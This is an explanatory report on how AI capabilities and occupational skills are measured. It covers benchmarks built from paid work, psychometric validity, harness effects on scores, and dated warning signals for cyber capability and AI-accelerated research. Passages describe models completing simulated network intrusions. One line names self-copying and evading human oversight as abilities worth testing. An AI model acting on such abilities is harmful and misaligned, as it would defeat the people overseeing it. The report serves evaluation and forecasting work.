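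The link also depends on when AI use was measured. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compares the same projections with the raw shares of Claude conversations in five samples. The coefficient was +43 in December 2024, then −8, −12 and −28, and finally −68 in February 2026. Only the last was statistically significant. Since the projections were the same each time, the change came entirely from how people used Claude. A researcher could have concluded from the first sample that AI use was greatest in growing occupations, and the opposite from the last.

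Anthropic found no clear difference in unemployment between the most exposed workers and those with no exposure. It also found that people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start jobs in exposed occupations, but this result was barely statistically significant. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who use payroll records, reported a larger effect in August 2026, with employment of young people in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. Such effects may appear first among young workers, but hiring can also slow because of interest rates or earlier overexpansion.

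Combining AI exposure scores may help explain unemployment risk. Lund and colleagues describe work by Frank and others, who found that individual scores correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with one another. A combination of five frameworks explained about 30% of the differences in unemployment risk between occupations. Lund and colleagues also cite Klein Teeselink and Carey, who studied job postings in 39 countries. Postings in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.1%, but wages stagnated and jobs disappeared only where automation lowered the expertise that the work required. Two occupations with the same exposure score can therefore have different prospects for jobs and wages.

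### Tests made from paid work

Two tests from autumn 2025 score AI on real work instead of relying on opinions about it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks from professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, in 44 occupations across nine major sectors of the US economy. The AI must produce a finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Experts in the occupation then compare the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which is which.

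In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI reported about 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Patwardhan and colleagues described progress as roughly linear, but the score rose by at least six points a month between these two results, and at that pace it would have passed 100% within another three months. The rise therefore has to slow as scores approach 100%, whether or not AI is still improving.

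The public part of GDPval has 220 tasks, five for each occupation. Each task is worth 20 percentage points of an occupation's score, so a jump in a single occupation is weak evidence of a new capability. Patwardhan and colleagues found that more reasoning effort, more context and a better harness improved the results.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects had taken people an average of about 29 hours each. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work, and the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

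That is 6 projects out of 240, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 5.3%. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the figure is now a baseline for comparison rather than a description of current agents. A score so close to zero also hides improvement in work that clients would still reject. To detect such improvement, Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare the agents' work in pairs. Newer agents did better in these comparisons, even though clients would still have rejected most of their work. The pairwise ratings are therefore more likely than the acceptance rate to give early warning.

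The two tests appeared about a month apart. GDPval's results suggested that AI was near parity with professionals, while the results on freelance projects suggested almost complete failure. These results are compatible because GDPval's tasks are shorter and come with clear instructions, whereas many freelance projects involve visual work and several kinds of file. Neither score shows how much of an occupation AI can take over. But both tests have an advantage over exposure scores for early warning, because a developer can run a new model on them before release.

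### What moves each measure

| Measure | What makes it move | Effect of a new AI model |
|---|---|---|
| O\*NET | Jobs change, or analysts judge them differently | None until the job changes and its update comes |
| ESCO | The Commission revises its entries | None until a revision |
| Job advertisements | Employers ask for different skills | Indirect, after employers react |
| Eloundou and colleagues' scores | New ratings or a revised task list | None unless someone rates the tasks again |
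| Felten, Raj and Seamans's scores | New judgements about abilities, or new O\*NET ratings | None unless someone repeats the judgements |
| Anthropic's observed exposure | Users bring different tasks or delegate more | Indirect, and none for tasks rated zero in 2023 |
| Copilot applicability score | Use or success rates change | Direct if success improves, but only in new logs |
| GDPval and Remote Labor Index | A better model, a better harness or different judges | Direct, once someone runs the test |

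When one of these numbers rises, researchers can use the others to find out why. Suppose a new set of ratings puts accountants' exposure at 60%, up from 40%. Researchers could test the best models from both dates on the same accounting tasks, with the same harness and judges. If the newer models did no better, the raters had probably become more generous. If the newer models did much better but accountants' use of AI had barely changed, capability had risen ahead of adoption, and job advertisements for accountants would be unlikely to show it yet.

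## Why a skill score means something different for an AI system

The assumptions that employers make about a person's exam score each need checking when the score belongs to an AI system. An accountant who passes a professional exam has answered only a sample of questions, but employers draw much wider conclusions from her result. Human abilities tend to go together, so employers assume that someone who can apply tax rules can also follow a client's instructions. They can compare her with thousands of other candidates, and they expect her to be about as good next month as she was in the exam. She also has one body, has one memory and does one job at a time, so there is no doubt about who earned the score.

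### Measurement invariance

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner et al., 2025) describes how psychologists build a test. They write questions for a defined group, such as English-speaking adults, try them on a sample of that group, and keep the questions whose answers vary together as their theory predicts. An AI model can also get a score on the finished test, but the psychologists checked what scores mean only for the group the test was designed for, which did not include AI models.

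A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in every group that takes it. In symbols, F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where X is the score, ξ is the underlying ability, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. Once we know someone's ability, learning their group should not change the score we expect.

A simple model of a test shows how this can fail. The score is α + λξ plus random noise, where ξ is the ability, α is the part of the score that doesn't depend on it, and λ is how strongly the score rises with it. The figures below are invented and assume an exam marked out of 100 and an ability scale from 0 to 10.

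| Group | α | λ | Ability implied by a score of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 8 | 7 |
| Models trained on similar questions | 60 | 4 | 4 |

A tester who applied the human values to a model would overrate it by three points. They would also underrate its progress, because an eight-point rise means one step of ability in a person but two in a model.

Professional exams could fail the condition in this way. A person who has memorised a great deal of law has usually spent years studying how lawyers work, but a model can learn the same material from text alone. Examiners also have little reason to check whether candidates invent court decisions, because human candidates rarely do. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI had generated, though one incident doesn't show that the bar exam is invalid for models.

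Most direct tests of invariance concern personality and attitudes. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) concludes that either current models lack personality in the human sense or the tests measure something else in them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, a bias of up to 1.5 points.

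The scoring can hide this bias. If a model answers 4 out of 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", the second answer is reversed to 2, and the average is 3. Human averages on one such test run from about 2.9 to 3.7, so the model's score looks ordinary even though its answers contradict each other. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in realistic tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and in some cases higher scores went with the opposite behaviour.

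This is only indirect evidence about tests of skill. A model that solves an equation has solved it, whether or not its answers to a personality test are meaningful. But it may not be able to do the other things that a person with the same score can do.

Invariance can also fail between models. MMLU, the test of 57 subjects, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. If fine-tuning raises a model's law score by 10 points and lowers its chemistry score by 30, its average over these questions rises by about 4 points. Someone using that average to track chemical knowledge would see an improvement even though the model had become much worse at chemistry.

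Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are good at ranking models. When researchers recreate a test with new questions, the ranking often stays the same even though the scores change, at least among models trained on the same data. A warning triggered by a fixed score, such as 80%, therefore needs more evidence behind it than a claim that one model is better than another.

### How AI abilities go together

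In people, a single general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores on cognitive tests. Models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for those in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

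In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for patterns in benchmark scores beyond the general factor. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The largest component accounted for about half of the variation and gave every benchmark listed a positive weight. The second, which was only borderline significant, weighted agentic tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, in the opposite direction from tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all Claude models, which explains the title, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

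These correlations come partly from mixing generations of models. If researchers gave the same tests to people aged 5 to 25, nearly all abilities would rise with age, and the general factor would look stronger than it does among adults. Epoch AI warns of the same effect when a benchmark includes both very old and very new models. Burnham's method also uses similar models' scores to fill in missing ones, which may make the pattern look tidier than it is.

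Studies also disagree about the number of factors. The ADeLe Team, researchers who promote a different approach, point out that one 2023 study found three factors and another found only one. They attribute the disagreement to narrow sets of benchmarks and a changing population of models. Factor analysis detects only abilities that vary between the models in the sample, so it can't reveal an ability that every model has, or one that no model has yet.

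Burnham offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so improving it improves the model at every task. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. He considers Claude models slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had focused on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

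Which indicators are useful depends on which of the two explanations is right. If the deep one is right, a jump in a general index is a warning about every ability, including untested ones. If the contingent one is right, a jump in mathematics is little evidence of one in biology, and it would be more useful to find out which training data and practice environments developers are buying. Burnham suggests testing models on an unusual task they weren't trained for and checking whether the results follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what was in the training data.

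### No settled population

A candidate's percentile is the percentage of people who did worse, and it is informative because the population of candidates is fairly stable. There is no comparable population of models. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals. Suppose a model beats 600 of 1,000 others, and developers then upload 500 variants of a weaker model. The first model now beats 1,100 of 1,500, so its percentile rises from 60 to 73 without any change in its ability.

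Researchers disagree about whether one model counts as one test-taker. Some treat it as an individual, while others compare the spread of its answers with the spread in a human population, or instruct it to play many different people. The choice determines what a difference in scores means, so testers need to make it before they collect data.

### One model, two scores

A person brings the same memory to every test, but developers can change how much an AI system remembers. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It reported that the model's best score on the same set of unfamiliar games was 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects the model to the test) and 99.9% with another.

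The standard harness is the same for all developers and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness uses the provider's context management. For Astra, this preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compresses long histories instead of losing them.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (approximate cost) | Provider's context management (approximate cost) |
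|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

Astra scored higher with the provider's context management and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. Changing the effort level changed the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness and by about 3 points with the provider's context management. The higher scores also cost less. A score therefore measures a model, a harness and a budget together, and the effect of the budget can depend on the harness.

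Neither condition closely matches how people took the test. ARC Prize's human participants had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The standard harness gives a model notes but removes most of its memory of its earlier thinking.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare developers on equal terms, and the provider's version to test how well a model works with the features designed for it. A capability is what a system can do when someone sets it up well, so the higher score measures it better. The lower score is more useful for tracking a trend, provided that earlier models used the same harness.

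Mixing scores from different harnesses produces a false trend. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard harness, an apparent gain of 92 points. On the standard harness alone, the gain was 55 points, which is still very large compared with how slowly human test scores change.

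An earlier result had suggested that the standard harness understated models' ability. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra five weeks later showed a large effect in the same direction. An observer who relied only on the standard harness would have underestimated how close OpenAI's models were to completing the test.

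### Rating what a task demands

When scores depend heavily on the test and on the other models in the sample, one remedy is to rate the tasks themselves. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. The rubrics describe levels from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". A puzzle about which conclusions follow from a set of statements might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.

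GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings correlated with the consensus ratings of five people at 0.86 on average. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and defined a model's ability on each scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, much as METR defines a time horizon.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test repeated the hardest of these questions 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each difficulty level would be the same. The calculation doesn't use other models' results, so new releases cannot change the value.

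The next table uses a numerical example from Zhou and colleagues, with invented names for the four abilities.

| | Knowledge | Logic | Reading | Spatial reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| The task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The model has more than enough ability on three of the scales, but it scores 2 for logic and the task requires 4, so it will probably fail. If a later version reached 4 for logic, it would succeed about half the time. A developer could rate a dangerous task this way before any model can do it, then track the abilities where models fall short.

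To make more precise predictions, the researchers trained a classifier for each model on the demand ratings and on how hard it was to guess the answer. On new tasks, the classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. A fine-tuned language model that read the questions directly did almost as well, at 0.79. On entirely new benchmarks, the demand-based classifiers fell to 0.75, but the alternatives fell much further.

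These results cover new questions for models that the researchers had already tested, so they do not show that the method can predict when a future model will gain an ability. The predictions got worse mainly for reasoning models, partly because the question set had too few questions hard enough to challenge them. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1. All the questions were text, so agents that use tools would need an extended version of the method. A different rating model might apply the rubrics differently, as happened with exposure scores.

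Zhou and the rest of the ADeLe Team argue that their method is better than single-number measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's time horizon. One of their scales, Volume, measures how long a task would take a competent person, so it closely resembles the time horizon. Their argument is strongest for tasks that take people equally long but require different abilities. A single number is still easier to extrapolate, and the team has not published a comparable record of dated forecasts.

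### Levels tied to human abilities

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, measures AI against human abilities. Its paper *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025) explains that human abilities are relatively fixed, so a scale tied to them should stay meaningful as AI advances. Three of the OECD's nine indicators (robotic intelligence, manipulation and vision) concern perceiving and acting in the physical world. The other six cover language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, knowledge (with learning and memory), and critical thinking (with metacognition, awareness of one's own thinking).

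Each indicator has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as search engine retrieval, and level 5 covers the full corresponding human ability. Experts assign levels using benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems, and their own judgement where no good test exists.

According to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, GPT-4o was at level 3 for language. The OECD requires a system to show most aspects of a level consistently and reliably, so the rating means that GPT-4o met this standard for level 3 but not for level 4. A model that succeeded at level-4 tasks half the time would stay at level 3, whereas Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on their scales as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

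The strict rule suits a government deciding whether schools or employers can rely on AI, but it makes the levels a late indicator. A model could improve for a long time within level 3 before its rating changed. The published ratings describe AI as of November 2024, and the OECD planned its first regular update for early 2026. It also planned a monthly expert survey, which could give earlier notice by showing when researchers begin to make progress on abilities AI still lacks.

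The OECD acknowledges that the levels are hard to compare across indicators, because some scales use average people as the standard and others use experts. The ADeLe Team criticise the ratings for relying on expert opinion instead of being calculated from test results, but consider them a simpler, complementary account for policymakers.

### Keeping the two kinds of measure connected

| | AI capability measures | Occupational skill measures |
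|---|---|---|
| Unit measured | A model with its harness and budget | A job as people do it |
| Comparison group | Other AI systems, or people given the same tasks | Other occupations |
| Speed of change | Weeks to months | Usually years |
| Cause of change | A new model, better elicitation or a different test | Changes in the work, or new judgements about it |
| Proper use | Tracking and forecasting what AI can do | Planning training, and finding where a capability would matter |

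The last row is a good reason to keep the measures connected. A database of occupations can show which jobs depend on reading images and what else those jobs require, while a higher score for reading images doesn't by itself show whose work might change. In a 2026 working paper, the OECD maps its indicators to occupations and finds that some are most exposed to language and reasoning systems, others to robotics and machine vision. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes the resulting AI Capability Gap Index, which compares AI with job requirements in all nine domains.

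In a simplified example, two jobs both need level 4 in language, and the second also needs level 4 in manipulation. If AI rises from level 3 to level 4 in language and stays at level 2 in manipulation, it closes the gap for the first job but is still two levels short in manipulation for the second. Officials could then review training and hiring plans for the first job before those for the second. They would still need evidence of adoption, since the OECD cautions that its indicators do not predict whether AI will replace workers.

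Occupational data can also suggest what to test. GDPval, for example, takes its tasks from professionals. But occupational data cover only paid work. No occupation consists of copying oneself to another computer or evading human oversight, so a developer who chose tests only from a list of jobs would miss these abilities.

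## How well the indicators warned in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems became able to carry out long intrusions into computer networks and began to speed up AI research. Both capabilities changed fast enough to test the indicators against dated events. Researchers were already tracking both, so the dates of their estimates show how much warning was available.

### The trend in cyber tasks

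AISI has the most useful record for cyber capability because it estimated the pace of progress twice before the largest change. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) describes tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, for example by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours. AISI then calculates each model's 80% time horizon.

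AISI gives every model a simple harness and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. In its simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million and expects that recent models would do better with even more. The low limit lets AISI compare old and new models. Without it, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI accepts that the results understate what models can do.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers research on more than 30 systems, but the doubling-time estimate uses only the few that were the most capable of their time. When AISI left out each of these models in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

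The table gives a rough calculation of the horizons to expect from each trend. It assumes that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, was exactly on the trend line. AISI put that model's horizon at 16 minutes.

| Doubling time | Expected 80% horizon in April 2026 | Expected date of an 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 28 minutes | Around the end of 2028 |
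| 4.7 months | 41 minutes | August 2027 |

By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed all six AISI tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt and within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. AISI reported that both models had substantially exceeded both trends, but it could not tell whether the results were the start of a faster trend or an isolated jump.

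On these figures, Mythos Preview was about 15 months ahead of even the faster trend. That is probably an overestimate, because Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line and six tasks is a small sample. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 months, from a wider set of tests, is probably closer. Even by that estimate, anyone who planned by the February trend would have been months late, and later still if they had used the November trend.

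AISI's measure also reached its limit just as models improved most. A model that succeeds on all six tasks could still have a true success rate as low as 61% on tasks of that kind (at 95% confidence). A perfect score therefore does not prove that the model meets the 80% standard on eight-hour tasks in general, or show how it would do on tasks of 20 or 50 hours.

AISI also calculated the pace from METR's tests of software tasks, where 80% horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The two organisations built their tests separately, so their agreement before Mythos Preview makes the February estimate more credible. METR's results provide little evidence about the jump itself, because METR was also running out of long tasks.

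### Simulated attacks and lead time

AISI's cyber ranges are harder to saturate. Each simulates a small company's network, and the model starts with access to part of it. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, one of the ranges, when AISI tested it ahead of its limited release in April.

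Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. These results show that both models can complete The Last Ones, but they don't firmly rank the two, because with so few attempts the 95% confidence intervals are wide (31% to 83% for 6 successes and 11% to 60% for 3). The first completion of Cooling Tower by any model came from a later version of a model that AISI had already tested, so a tester who checks a model only when it first appears can miss a change in what it can do.

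These signals can be measured against OpenAI's later announcement, on 1 September 2026, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the level of cyber capability it calls Critical.

| Date | What AISI found | Time before OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Cyber horizons double every 8 months | 9 to 10 months |
| February 2026 | Cyber horizons double every 4.7 months | 6 to 7 months |
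| April 2026 | A model completes The Last Ones | 4 to 5 months |
| May 2026 | Two models exceed both trends, and one completes Cooling Tower | 3 to 4 months |

The first two rows overstate how well the indicators warned. Nobody had decided in advance what doubling time would count as an alarm, and a forecaster who extended either trend would have expected much weaker models by September. AISI also made the February estimate internally, so the government could have used it about three months before the public saw it in May.

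The completion of The Last Ones is a better warning because it had a stated test and a clear date. It gave early warning that a developer would declare a model Critical, but not that AI could finish such an intrusion, since the completion was itself that event. Four months is plenty of time to test a model, but probably not enough for a large organisation to replace insecure software. The date of OpenAI's announcement is also an imperfect marker, because it depended on when OpenAI trained and tested the model as well as on what the model could do.

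AISI's simulations had no active defenders, so they could not show whether a model would succeed against a company that was watching for intruders. AISI is adding defenders to new versions. Real hacking incidents involving AI agents became public during the summer and confirmed that the danger extended beyond simulations. They were late indicators, coming months after the first completed simulation.

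### Early signs of faster AI research

No single event marks a speedup in research the way a completed intrusion marks a capability for hacking, so the speedup needs a definition. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the one in Anthropic's safety policy. It is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause.

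Several indicators moved before anyone could apply this test. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's from Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Todd noted that much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing at ten times a year and OpenAI at three to four times.

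Suppose one company has revenue of $80 million that grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has revenue of $20 million that grows 10-fold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed. A total can accelerate just because the faster-growing company makes up more of it. The same problem comes up again in the dispute over benchmark scores.

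Another signal came in April, when Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI helped Anthropic as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

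Anthropic had used a staff survey in its February risk report too, as part of its case that the danger from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that case in May and found the survey weak because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR had also found in earlier research that people judge their own speedup poorly in such surveys. METR agreed that the risk from the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

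Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research. In its review, METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially well before that, and recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators.

One indicator that Anthropic did publish was the amount of code its engineers produce. *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI can write long programs where a person would write short ones, and researchers spend much of their time on work other than coding. The fourfold and eightfold figures correctly indicated that the models were improving, but neither measured the rate of improvement.

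### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR tried to measure that directly, working with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published the results on 5 November. thezvi reproduces its list of what it could see, which includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amount that agents spent on them
- records of training compute, and of gains in the efficiency of algorithms
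- staff numbers, and which employees had contributed which advances
- staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents over time
- about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed beforehand.

Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

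The main result is that AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) quotes METR's comparison that Anthropic gained about as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. METR judges overall, partly from evidence it could not publish, that progress on well-specified tasks is now roughly twice as fast, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

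A figure of 1.9 would not have triggered the acceleration detector that Ho and colleagues proposed, which had a threshold of 2, and it would not strictly meet a policy that requires a doubling. But the interval extends well above and below 2, so the index alone is not enough to determine whether the pace has doubled. It can show with some confidence that the pace rose by at least 50%.

METR also tried to find the cause of the acceleration, and is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which METR considers very uncertain. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

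The effect so far comes mainly from AI that assists researchers. METR saw some signs that AI working alone will soon contribute more. It found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data.

METR lists reasons why the index could be misleading in either direction. The tasks are easy to check, and models may have improved less on other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress further, making today's figure too low a guide to the coming months.

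### The twelvefold productivity polls

In October, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and a gain for one person does not produce an equal gain for the company.

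Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, argues that a number of this size is nevertheless about what a doubling of progress would require. Her argument has three steps:

- Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If the two contribute equally and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.
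- Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, tripling the pace without extra computing power takes 3², or 9, times as much labour.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the new pace grows over time. Cotra guesses that it is now about 10 times the old amount.

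Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and the second step is particularly sensitive to the assumed shares of labour and experiments. If labour accounted for 70% of the work of discovery and experiments for 30%, tripling the pace would take only about 5 times the labour. With the shares reversed, it would take about 39 times, so the calculation offers little support for its result of 12.

By the same method, the fourfold gain that staff reported in April, treated as four times the labour, would make algorithms improve twice as fast and overall progress 1.5 times as fast. Under Cotra's assumptions, the April estimate was therefore roughly compatible with the acceleration that METR later measured, although it sounded much larger. If Anthropic had asked the same staff the same well-framed question every month, as METR's criticisms in May suggest it should have, the trend in their answers might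 have been a usable early signal even if their estimates of the gain's size were badly wrong.

### What the redactions removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, so most of METR's most informative evidence is missing from the report. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Chan and Huamani also mention disagreements within METR's team.

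Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thinks that revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers speed up too. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions. He writes that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", and that the company will publish its own analysis.

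METR's published index values support one of its two main claims, that progress sped up, and outsiders can partly check that claim against public benchmarks. The redactions hide almost all of METR's reasons for the other claim, that AI caused most of the speedup, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Its independence and unusual access are good reasons to give that judgement weight, but they don't replace the redacted evidence.

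### Catching up, spending more or jumping once

Outsiders have proposed other explanations. In a November 2026 comment in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist compares OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest developers on the public Epoch index. The leading models' pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but nostalgebraist attributes this to a speedup at OpenAI and finds none at Anthropic at the time. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and the company caught up.

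Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. The leading models are not improving at about four times the old rate, as they should be if AI assistance had doubled the pace again on top of the gain from reasoning models. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may have come from the same change in training, a year later. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents in 2024 were not good enough to help much.

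This is a serious challenge to using October 2025 as evidence of automation. METR's account is partly compatible with it, since METR also thinks other causes mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about what sustains the pace now. A steady pace would not settle this, because Cotra argues that AI has to help more and more just to maintain a doubled rate. Evidence from OpenAI would be more informative, because its researchers use agents heavily and the company had already gone through its change in training. A second speedup there would be hard to explain as catching up.

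OpenAI's published evidence is mixed. Its models' log-perplexity has fallen much faster since February 2026, but OpenAI attributes only the smaller part of that to automation. In its record of agents' work, the 50% time horizon has grown quickly, while the 80% horizon has grown slowly.

Another possible cause of the acceleration is faster growth in spending and other inputs. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that this growth appears to explain much of it, though their analysis leaves open how much AI contributed. METR's confidence about training compute does not fully rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff, training data and computing power for experiments. To separate these causes, outsiders would need Anthropic's spending in each category over time, which is among the data the company is least willing to publish.

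The shape of the rise is also in dispute. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a sudden jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also matches the data well. The shape affects forecasts because a jump from training a larger model raises every later value without changing the pace of later growth, while a steeper slope makes each year's growth faster. With only about a year of models since October 2025, the two shapes are hard to tell apart.

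### Models that the public had not seen

METR's estimate also benefited from models that outsiders couldn't test. The Indian Express lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. thezvi notes that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of about 1.7 in the system card it published with Claude Haiku 5.5. Newer internal models raised this to 1.9.

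The statistical difference is small, since 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The internal models matter more for the shape of the curve. thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models can still describe 2026 as a single step at Mythos Preview with no lasting change in pace, but that this description doesn't hold once the internal models are included. dprkay agrees that a jump alone does not fit.

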